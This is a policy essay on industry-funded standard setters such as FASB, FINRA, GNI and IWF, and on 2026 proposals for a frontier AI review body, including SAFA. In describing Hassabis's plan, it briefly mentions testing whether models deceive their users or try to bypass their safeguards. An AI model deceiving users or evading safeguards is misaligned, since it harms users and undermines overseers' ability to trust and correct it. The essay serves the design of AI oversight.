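# Industry-funded standard setters under commercial pressure, and what their record implies for a joint body on frontier AI release

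## What an industry-funded standard setter is

An industry-funded standard setter is a private body that writes rules for the industry that funds it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for companies listed on US stock exchanges. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for forest management and licenses a label for wood and paper that meet them. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has a code for technology companies that receive government demands to censor users or hand over their data. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to get them removed. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers. Each claims to serve the public, and each gets much of its money from firms that could lose heavily under a strict rule. Proposals made in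 2026 would create a similar body to test frontier AI models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, before their developers offer them to users.

### Why industries create them

The usual argument for industry-funded standard setters is expertise. The facts a regulator needs are often trade secrets, or know-how that only insiders have. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that an industry body can pay market salaries, which government agencies often cannot. When the FASB began work in 1973, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, likewise expected private expertise and resources to benefit investors, as it recalls in a policy statement (SEC 2003).

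Speed is a related advantage. At FINRA, according to Thomas, a minor rule change takes effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale revision often takes a few months, which is faster than most legislatures work.

A shared rule can also protect careful firms. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals may lose customers to them, and a rule that binds every competitor removes that disadvantage. This works only where membership is compulsory, because careless firms can stay out of a voluntary body.

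Reputation matters most where customers cannot check for themselves. A shopper cannot tell from a plank how the owner managed the forest, so an outside body's label has commercial value. Public criticism can also give companies a reason to support such a body. MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative* links the founding of the GNI in 2008 to public concern that large technology companies were complicit in censorship in China and elsewhere.

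Fear of legislation is another motive for industry to fund a standard setter. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads. In his letter, which Carpenter and Moss (2014) reprint in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's wish for oversight while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to adopt the railroads' view as it aged and to shield them from hostile laws. A private body can serve the same purpose as this government agency, and more cheaply. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, not of what the Commission did.

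A firm that joins a private body to avoid a law wants the body's rules to be only strict enough to satisfy legislators. How strict that makes the rules depends on how credible the threat of a law is, and that threat can fade once the body exists.

### Five separate jobs

Calling a standard setter "independent" means little without specifying the job, because its funders may control one job and not another. The jobs are paying for the body, writing the rules, inspecting firms, punishing firms that break the rules, and appointing the board.

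The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires listed companies to pay a levy that funds the FASB, and the SEC reviews the amount each year. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, reported that 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in 2024, with each company's share based on its market value. The FASB has seven full-time members, who write the standards. According to the SEC Historical Society, it replaced a board of volunteers who had kept their jobs in accounting firms or industry. A parent foundation appoints the members after hearing the SEC's views on candidates. Auditors check the companies' accounts and the SEC acts against offenders; the FASB does not inspect or punish anyone.

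By law, most of the foundation's trustees must have had no association with a public accounting firm while in office or in the two years before. This test of independence does not cover ties to the listed companies, which pay the levy and must follow the standards.

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes those that break the rules. It is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), meaning a private, member-funded body whose rules legally bind its members under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the SEC. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA's board has 23 seats: 12 for public members, who cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. The public members, whom governance rules usually call independent, hold a majority, but the board itself appoints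 them from names its nominating committee puts forward, according to FINRA.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is almost the reverse case. Its *Governance Charter* gives companies at most 6 of 13 board seats. The others go to non-governmental organisations, academics, an investor and an independent chair, so the companies cannot write the rules alone. However, each company picks its own assessor from those the GNI has accredited and negotiates the fee with the assessor directly. Expelling a company takes two thirds of the full board and at least half of each constituency's votes, so the company directors can block an expulsion if enough of them vote together.

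The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) received £4.86 million of its £7.05 million income, or about 69%, from members' subscriptions in the year to March 2025 (*Trustees' Annual Report & Accounts*, 2025). The members elect only three of its 11 trustees. The board selects the six independent trustees and the chair through open competition. The IWF's use of UK criminal law to judge reports limits its funders' influence more than the board's makeup does. Parliament wrote the definition of an illegal image, so funders cannot soften it by pressing the IWF.

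| Body | Founded | Who pays | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Sanction | The state's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | 1973 | Listed companies, through a compulsory levy | Seven full-time board members | Companies' outside auditors | None of its own; the SEC can act | The SEC recognises the standards, reviews the levy and can overrule the board |
| FSC | 1993 | Certified firms, through fees; also members and donors | Members, voting in environmental, social and economic chambers | Certifiers that the firm chooses and pays | Suspension or loss of the certificate | No supervisor |
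| GNI | 2008 | Member companies, through voluntary dues; also foundations and other donors | Board of companies, non-governmental organisations, investors and academics | Accredited assessors that the company chooses and pays | Special review, then expulsion | No supervisor |
| IWF | 1996 | Member companies, through voluntary subscriptions; also grants | Parliament defines illegal images; an IWF code covers their removal | The IWF's own analysts | Suspension or loss of membership | Police and prosecutors recognise its role; it has an agreement with the regulator Ofcom |
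| FINRA | 2007, from a merger of older regulators | Brokerage firms, through compulsory fees | FINRA, subject to the SEC | FINRA's own examiners | Fines, restitution, suspension, permanent bar | The SEC supervises it and hears appeals |

In the FSC's row, a certifier is a company that inspects a firm against a standard and issues or refuses a certificate. In the IWF's row, Ofcom is the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act. Under a memorandum the two signed in November 2025, the IWF, a charity, supplies data and advice, while Ofcom keeps the power to act against platforms (IWF and Ofcom, 2026).

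### How payers can press on a body

Payers can use money in four ways, and which of them are open depends on how the body divides the five jobs.

The simplest way for a firm to put pressure on a standard setter is to withhold dues. When dues are voluntary, a firm can stop paying by leaving the body, and it can also delay payment or refuse an increase. It doesn't need to ask for a weaker rule. The GNI's charter requires the board to set a scope of work that reflects "the level of company participation and available funding", so a drop in income leads to less work. The IWF's trustees list reliance on key funders among the charity's main risks. They also aim to hold enough in reserve to run its hotline and essential support for a year, which would give the charity more time in a dispute with a large member.

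When a member leaves a voluntary standard setter, the body loses the member's fees, its authority over the member's conduct, and the credibility that a well-known name gave it. The largest firms therefore have the most leverage, especially where fees rise with revenue, as they do at the Global Network Initiative. A broker, by contrast, cannot leave FINRA without leaving the business.

Where firms choose their inspectors, they can shop for a lenient one. Inspectors compete for clients, and one known for failing them will lose work to more lenient ones. This can happen without the board's knowledge, even when the standard is strict and the board is independent. Accreditation is the common safeguard. Under the GNI's charter, any participant can also submit a new written concern about an assessor's independence, which the board then decides by simple majority.

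A compulsory levy stops firms from withholding money, but they can still lobby the legislature or agency that controls the standard setter to overrule a standard, cut its budget or choose different board members. The SEC used this kind of budget power in early 2026, when it cut the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the levy-funded regulator of US auditors, by 9.4% and its support fee by 18.4%. CFO Dive reported that some observers expected the cut to constrain enforcement. The SEC had also sent the board a budget letter, which an SEC order calls a "passback", more than three weeks before the board adopted its budget.

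None of this proves that audit firms or listed companies asked for the cut. The FASB's support fee fell 11% in the same year, and Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that this looked like ordinary cost-cutting. A levy therefore takes away the payers' power to withhold a body's funding or withdraw from it, and makes the integrity of whoever controls the body matter more.

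### Capture, and what counts as evidence of it

A rule-making body is captured when it serves the firms it exists to constrain. Carpenter and Moss, writing about government regulation, use a stricter definition, in which regulation is captured when it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, an industry's benefiting from a rule does not by itself show capture, because the benefit may come from a mistake or a coincidence, or be a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

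They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit, but the public still gains compared with having no rules. This distinction is harder to apply to a private body, because the alternative may be a law rather than no rules. If an industry set up the body to head off a law, the fair comparison is with the law that legislators would otherwise have passed.

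According to Carpenter and Moss, anyone claiming capture must give an account of the public interest that critics could prove wrong, then show that policy shifted away from that interest and that industry action plausibly caused a good part of the shift. For an industry-funded body, the account can come from its own stated purposes and published reasons.

- A body changes a rule after pressure from payers and against its own stated reasons. This is the most telling, since the earlier reasons give the yardstick and the pressure gives a possible cause. Even so, the payers may have brought new evidence, or the body may have given up one rule to save the rest.
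- A violation goes unpunished although the body knew of it and had the power to act. Thin evidence, a small staff or a promise by the firm to mend its ways could each explain a single case. A pattern in which small members suffer for what large members get away with is much harder to explain innocently.
- A standard has no measurable effect on what firms do. Finding this out means comparing firms under the standard with similar firms outside it, and allowing for the chance that well-run firms were the ones that joined. Taken alone it is weak evidence of capture, because a badly designed standard made in good faith would give the same result.

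*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in the New Rambler Review, notes that Carpenter and Moss concede in a footnote that perhaps no case meets the full test without dispute. The closest they find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to US airline markets, but they think the proof is incomplete even there. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but defend it by arguing that false diagnoses are far more common.

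Accusations of regulatory capture are not reliable evidence of it. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of 41 regulations and guidance documents at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that groups in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether it was captured, even when they were given a common definition. Groups that did not get what they wanted were more likely to say the rulemaking was captured.

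A weak rule may also reflect a board's honest judgement. The SEC expects the FASB to consider its constituents' views and weigh the costs of each standard against the benefits, so a company's complaint about cost is a proper part of the process. But a company can make both an argument and a threat in the same letter. An outsider needs drafts, minutes and dated correspondence to tell which one influenced the board, and private bodies don't have to release these records. The FASB's procedures include public notice and comment, while the GNI's charter bars its staff, directors and assessors from disclosing even the existence of confidential board discussions.

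## What is proposed for frontier AI, and three views of it

In September 2026 reporters learned that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading developers of frontier models, were planning their own standards body with no government supervisor. Months earlier, all three had asked for some form of federal oversight. The plans published between April and November differ on who would pay for pre-release review, who would do the testing and whether anyone could stop a release.

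### The proposals of April to July

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed in April that Congress create an SRO for AI. The law would set up a new agency to supervise the SRO and would require the largest developers, as measured by computing power, revenue and research spending, to join. The agency would choose the Frontier Model Forum, an association to which most of the big labs already belong, as the SRO. The labs would fund it through fees, and each would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

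In Thomas's example, a lab's new model scores above a threshold on a benchmark for biological risk, so the lab must run further safety tests before release. If the results are poor, it must reduce the risk or hold the model back. If the lab releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the lab. If the SRO does nothing, the agency can sue, provided Congress has given it the power to enforce the rules directly.

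In early June President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight. Under it, the government can vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release (Newsday, 2026). The scheme is voluntary. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own plan the next day. Anthropic and Google followed within the month.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by a government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and already tests some models before release. Under the proposal, it could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the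 developer could release without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the review without repealing it, by giving CAISI too little money to finish on time.

Anthropic (2026) also wants a government agency in charge. Its rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding reviewer. It suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund might pay the evaluators.

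Anthropic lists options for stopping a release without firmly recommending any. An agency might fine a developer or bar it from releasing more models until it corrects a violation. Lawmakers might limit that power by letting the agency act only through a lawsuit, or only on listed violations rather than on its own judgement of the risk.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) is the closest of the three to Thomas's plan. Google calls its SRO a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Industry would fund it, independent directors and company representatives would share the board, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. Until the FARO had its own standards, each lab would hire an audit firm once a year to check whether the lab had followed its own published safety framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the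 lab would attest to the FARO that it had followed that framework. The FARO would receive audit reports in confidence, after the lab had a chance to fix what the auditors found. A lab with lax rules could pass such an audit as easily as one with strict rules, at least until the FARO adopted common standards.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill, private verifiers with a government licence would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

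The government also intervened directly in June. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which led the company to disable it temporarily, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. Both companies called these measures excessive, and the administration lifted them after informal negotiations. The episode gave the labs a practical reason to want a reviewer with published rules.

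Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposes a US standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as "Frontier-class", and would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test those models. The tests would cover cyberattacks and biological threats, and would check whether models deceive their users or try to bypass their safeguards.

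At first, labs would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to write tests that the labs have not seen, so that they cannot train their models to pass, and to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger were great enough. He sets no date for making the tests compulsory and does not say who would decide whether they were good enough.

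Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). So did David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI, who preferred it to direct government regulation. According to *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day, while Hassabis wanted a private body that would start with voluntary review. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) says that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want a body able to restrict access to dangerous models. That overstates their agreement, because OpenAI's June plan expressly denies CAISI the power to block a release.

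Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a similar plan inside the administration. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the story, describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of unpredictable interventions. They did not specify how the regulator would raise money, what tests it would run or what part the SEC would play.

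### From a federal plan to a private one

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the work then stopped. 李佳 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, that progress stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. Both accounts may be true. 李佳 adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

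The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies' discussions began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the planned body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and was due to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would operate without government oversight.

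SAFA's planned work, as 李佳 describes it, has four parts:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- deciding who is qualified to audit a model or a lab

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. CAISI does some testing now, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests but had not agreed how to divide the work.

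SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models it covers. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Their models could later come under SAFA's standards if they became capable enough. The group had not decided who could be a member.

The group discussed several well-known people for chief executive, chair and scientific advisers, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the investor David Friedberg; and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy until June 2026. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded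 the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of those named had not heard from the group, and it was unclear whether all were still under consideration. Christiano's two posts illustrate how few people with the expertise have no ties to a lab.

The reports describe no enforcement powers. 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* calls the planned standards voluntary. Stan notes that the companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, but SAFA would lack the legal backing that makes FINRA's rules binding. It could fine a lab only if the lab had agreed by contract to be fined, and a lab that disliked a ruling could leave. By early December the three companies had not announced a launch or said they had dropped the plan.

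Amodei meanwhile went back to asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, although his own company was one of the three planning SAFA.

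The two positions are compatible if SAFA is a stopgap until Congress acts. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Stanton expects them to push for AI legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response outside Anthropic to Amodei's proposals as chilly.

The table below compares the plans on the jobs that matter most for independence. It omits Amodei's November outline because that outline proposes principles for a law, not a particular reviewer.

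| Plan | Who would pay | Who would test or audit | Power to stop a release | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Labs, through compulsory fees | The SRO or outside auditors | Yes | A new agency has the final say on rules and penalties |
| OpenAI, June | Taxpayers; labs pay for a yearly audit | CAISI | No | CAISI evaluates and recommends |
| Anthropic, June | Labs, perhaps through a common fund, or the government | Independent evaluators, perhaps later an agency | One of several options | An agency enforces the rules |
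| Google, June | Industry | Audit firms that the labs hire | Not spelled out | A federal department supervises |
| Hassabis, July | Mostly industry | The new body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Not at first; later a model must pass | Federal oversight |
| Bessent plan, July | Open | Open | Open | The regulator reports to the SEC |
| SAFA, September | Not announced | Third parties, possibly SAFA too | Not announced | None |

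### The case for an industry-funded body

Supporters of such a body point to the cost and difficulty of the tests. Hassabis wants industry money because the work needs world-class researchers and a great deal of computing power. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, far above a civil servant's salary. The tests also go out of date quickly. Hassabis would revise them perhaps every quarter and drop those on which models had reached the top scores. Thomas's April plan would use FINRA's fast track for minor rules to change benchmarks.

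They also expect that a rule binding every lab would protect the careful ones, which is why Thomas insists on compulsory membership. The title of his April article says that AI companies can't regulate themselves.

In July Thomas also argued that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any government regulator will follow the party in power. A president has no such power over a private nonprofit board. CAISI's recent history lends this argument some support. Its director resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

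Thomas does not deny the risk of capture. He argues that every form of regulation has it, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby in private, and he offers several safeguards:

- Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three.
- Labs would elect the industry members together, instead of each holding a seat as in his April plan.
- The supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate.
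- The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to all their customers, so no single lab could threaten the budget.

The last two safeguards directly address pressures that payers have used elsewhere. Thomas's rule for appointing independent members is weaker. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents. Thomas wants this so that labs respect the people who judge them, but it would also let the labs veto a critic. The charge on computing power would not fully separate the payers from the firms under review, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

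The claim that only a private body can pay enough and move fast enough is also open to question. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom over pay, funding and procedure, but he says it has never done so, while it has created SROs for finance, the electricity grid and horse racing. OpenAI still asks Congress to give CAISI the flexible hiring rules it gave the office running CHIPS for America, which subsidises semiconductor factories. If that worked, much of the case for a private body would no longer hold, though Thomas's point about political control would remain.

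Others accept private expertise but doubt that one body should have all of it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed private governance in which companies may choose to join one of several government-certified private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits. As Thomas describes this kind of system, if one member fails seriously, the whole body can lose its certificate and every member its protection. Each firm therefore has a reason to join a strict body and monitor its fellow members. Thomas objects that this threat is weaker in a small body, where few firms have much to lose, and that setting a minimum size would lead back to something like an SRO.

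*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also proposes several bodies, but divides them by subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks to the health department. Private experts would develop and run the tests. A federal agency would make any decision to punish a lab or keep its model off the market, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect. Frazier gives two reasons for this federal role. US courts limit how far Congress can hand coercive power to private parties. He also expects that a single private body with the power to close a market would come under ever tighter federal control, as the brokers' regulators did, until it lost the speed that justified it.

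None of this is a defence of SAFA as the September reports describe it. Thomas's plan needs a law and a supervisor, Hassabis asked for federal oversight, and Ball's system requires a government to certify the private bodies. The best argument for SAFA is that it can start now, even if it is imperfect. Kahn similarly says of the FINRA model in general that it may not be the best one but might be the closest the United States will get under the current administration.

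### The case for public authority

Critics of industry funding reply that companies don't need to bribe anyone to weaken a body they pay for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. That conflict of interest undermined public trust when the crisis came. The authors also worry about a slower change they call "composition drift", in which board members who represent the public may acquire interests of their own and the board's priorities can shift even though the number of public seats stays the same.

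Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that only money from outside the industry fund the definition of a "safe" or a "tested" model, while industry money pays for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. They also want the reviewer's access to models guaranteed, because labs currently grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, and even an honest reviewer can miss a danger when the lab chooses what to show. They think the FINRA model could be a reasonable answer if its designers settle these points first.

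Other critics doubt it more deeply. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, considers self-regulation unworkable for technology companies. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called Hassabis's plan self-serving. All three appear in Kahn's article, as does Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI systems, who now directs the safety research organisation LawZero. Bengio accepts the practical argument for beginning with voluntary review, but he insists on a precise roadmap to compulsory review, along with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

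Bengio's demand exposes a gap in Hassabis's plan. If review becomes compulsory only once the tests are shown to work, someone has to decide when that has happened. Labs that help design the tests could delay the change for years, without ever opposing it, by repeatedly asking for improvements. Setting a date in law would prevent this, but it might also force labs to submit to tests that don't yet work.

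People also disagree about who should write these plans. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed slowing that competition, his company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere executive in that position has a stake in the answer, so Karpf wants the public to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

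Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that a company that drafts the rules can also shape which harms they cover, and that Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". Google's FARO would deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, while existing laws, with some amendments, would deal with most everyday uses. One good reason for the split is that a regulator of pandemic risks needs different staff from a regulator of chatbots for children. But it also means that the expert, well-funded body would never look at the uses of AI that reach most people.

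Some of the strongest statements for public authority come from the labs. OpenAI wrote in June that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Amodei warned about big technology companies while Anthropic was working on SAFA. The companies may believe what they say, or they may want a federal law because it would also bind their rivals and override a patchwork of state laws, as OpenAI's plan would. Either way, few people who favour industry funding claim that it should replace the state entirely.

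The government's interventions in June are an awkward case for the critics. It did act as the reviewer, but it intervened abruptly and followed no published standard. A public authority will not necessarily act on evidence or treat two labs alike, which is why Anthropic proposed courts, fixed lists of violations and equal treatment for equal models. To work, the critics' approach therefore needs an agency with money, staff and legal limits, which Congress has not yet created.

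### The case against a club

Other critics mainly fear that the body would serve its founders' interests. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Others in the industry raised the same worry when the plan for SAFA came out, particularly on behalf of open-weight developers, who might find it hard to take part in writing the standards.

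SAFA's reported scope fits that worry. Three companies would found the body, which would then choose the benchmarks that bring other companies' models under its standards. Meta and many open-weight developers would start outside it, and could later face rules they had no hand in writing. The standards would be voluntary, but if large customers, insurers or government buyers came to expect SAFA's approval, a company without it would lose business.

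Open-weight developers have a particular reason for concern, because once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, they cannot recall them or control how others alter them. A rule that a lab must be able to suspend a dangerous model after release would be easy for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to meet, because customers reach their main models through the companies' own servers. For an open-weight developer, the same rule would amount to a ban. Those who wrote it might have had only safety in mind, since the inability to recall a model is a real risk, so it is hard to prove from a standard's text that it was meant to exclude anyone.

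Thomas's July plan shows how the problem can arise even in a careful design. Companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the supervisor's rules but would have no part in the SRO. They could use only models on an official register, and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. Foreign labs would have to comply without a vote, because Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules. He accepts that incumbents would want to set the limits of membership to suit themselves, so he gives that decision to the supervisor.

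His April article answers the charge of exclusion more directly. A frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so complying with safety rules would add comparatively little and would not keep a serious competitor out. Public comment would also let newcomers object to an unfair rule before it took effect. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities. He would also give open-source developers a voice on the board. These answers deal well with the cost of compliance, but they are less convincing about rules that favour one way of releasing a model over another, since no amount of money would let an open-weight developer recall its weights.

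Zuckerberg and Huang are the best-known opponents, but the reports support only part of the argument that others attribute to them. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. 李佳 describes both men as sceptical of new AI regulation generally. Huang has called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific. Neither position requires any concern for smaller rivals. Meta would be outside the founding group and Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to build models quickly, so both have commercial reasons to prefer that no such body exist. Gomez's company also competes with the three founders. These interests don't make the objections wrong, but they do make complaints of a cartel no better as evidence than the founders' talk of safety.

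Sacks's reactions show how much the design matters. In July he preferred Hassabis's plan to direct government regulation, but after Amodei published his legislative outline in November, he called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Competitors can stay out of a private body but cannot avoid a government licence. Someone who fears a club of large companies may therefore consider a licence they helped to write worse than a private body, while someone who fears weak rules would see the fact that it is compulsory as its main advantage.

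### Where the views part

Most people in the debate over these plans want outside testing of the most dangerous models, and most accept that some industry expertise is necessary. They disagree on seven questions about how such bodies behave, and there is evidence on each from older industries.

1. **Does paying for a body buy its rules?** Thomas and Hassabis would trust a well-designed board to resist its funders, while Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would keep industry money away from the standards altogether. The FASB has had to write accounting rules that its payers disliked.
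2. **Do inspectors report against the firms that pay them?** Google would let each lab hire its own auditor, and Anthropic fears that labs will shop for a lenient one. Forest owners who want the FSC's label also choose and pay their certifiers.
3. **Can a body discipline its largest members?** Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. SAFA would begin with three, any of which could damage it by leaving, a difficulty that the GNI knows well.
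4. **Does it work when industry and public want the same result?** No lab wants its model to cause a catastrophe, but each has reasons to release before its rivals do. The IWF deals with material that almost no company wants to host, which makes it a test of how far shared interests can carry a voluntary body.
5. **Does supervision by the state cure the problem?** Thomas relies on a supervisor that can overrule the SRO, whereas Warren's complaint is about a body that already has one. FINRA is the example to which both sides appeal.
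6. **Do hazardous industries police themselves?** A bad accounting standard costs investors money, but a failure in a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor can kill people who never dealt with the company. Those industries set up bodies of their own after disasters.
7. **Do established firms use such bodies to keep rivals out?** Gomez says that this is already happening in AI. Thomas thinks the cost of frontier models makes it unlikely, and an agreement among competitors to limit releases would raise questions under antitrust law in any case.

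## Does paying for the body buy its rules? The Financial Accounting Standards Board

The FASB is a good test of whether companies that fund a standard setter get the rules they want, because its standards can cut those companies' reported profits. It also has to explain its decisions in public. Companies have fought several of its rules, and the board has won some of those fights and lost others.

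Two committees set U.S. accounting standards before the FASB. *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (Zeff, 2021) dates the Committee on Accounting Procedure to 1939–1959 and the Accounting Principles Board to 1959–1973. Their members served part-time and kept their usual jobs, so a member might have to vote on a rule that a client or employer disliked.

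The board's parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, separates the board from the companies and does not write standards. In 2004, when a bill in the House of Representatives threatened one of the board's rules, the foundation defended the board's independence but declined to discuss the rule's merits, leaving them to "the experts who comprise FASB", according to Accounting Today's *Bill threatens FASB's independence*. A finance director who complains to the foundation therefore reaches trustees who have no vote on the rule, though they can slowly affect the rules through the people they appoint.

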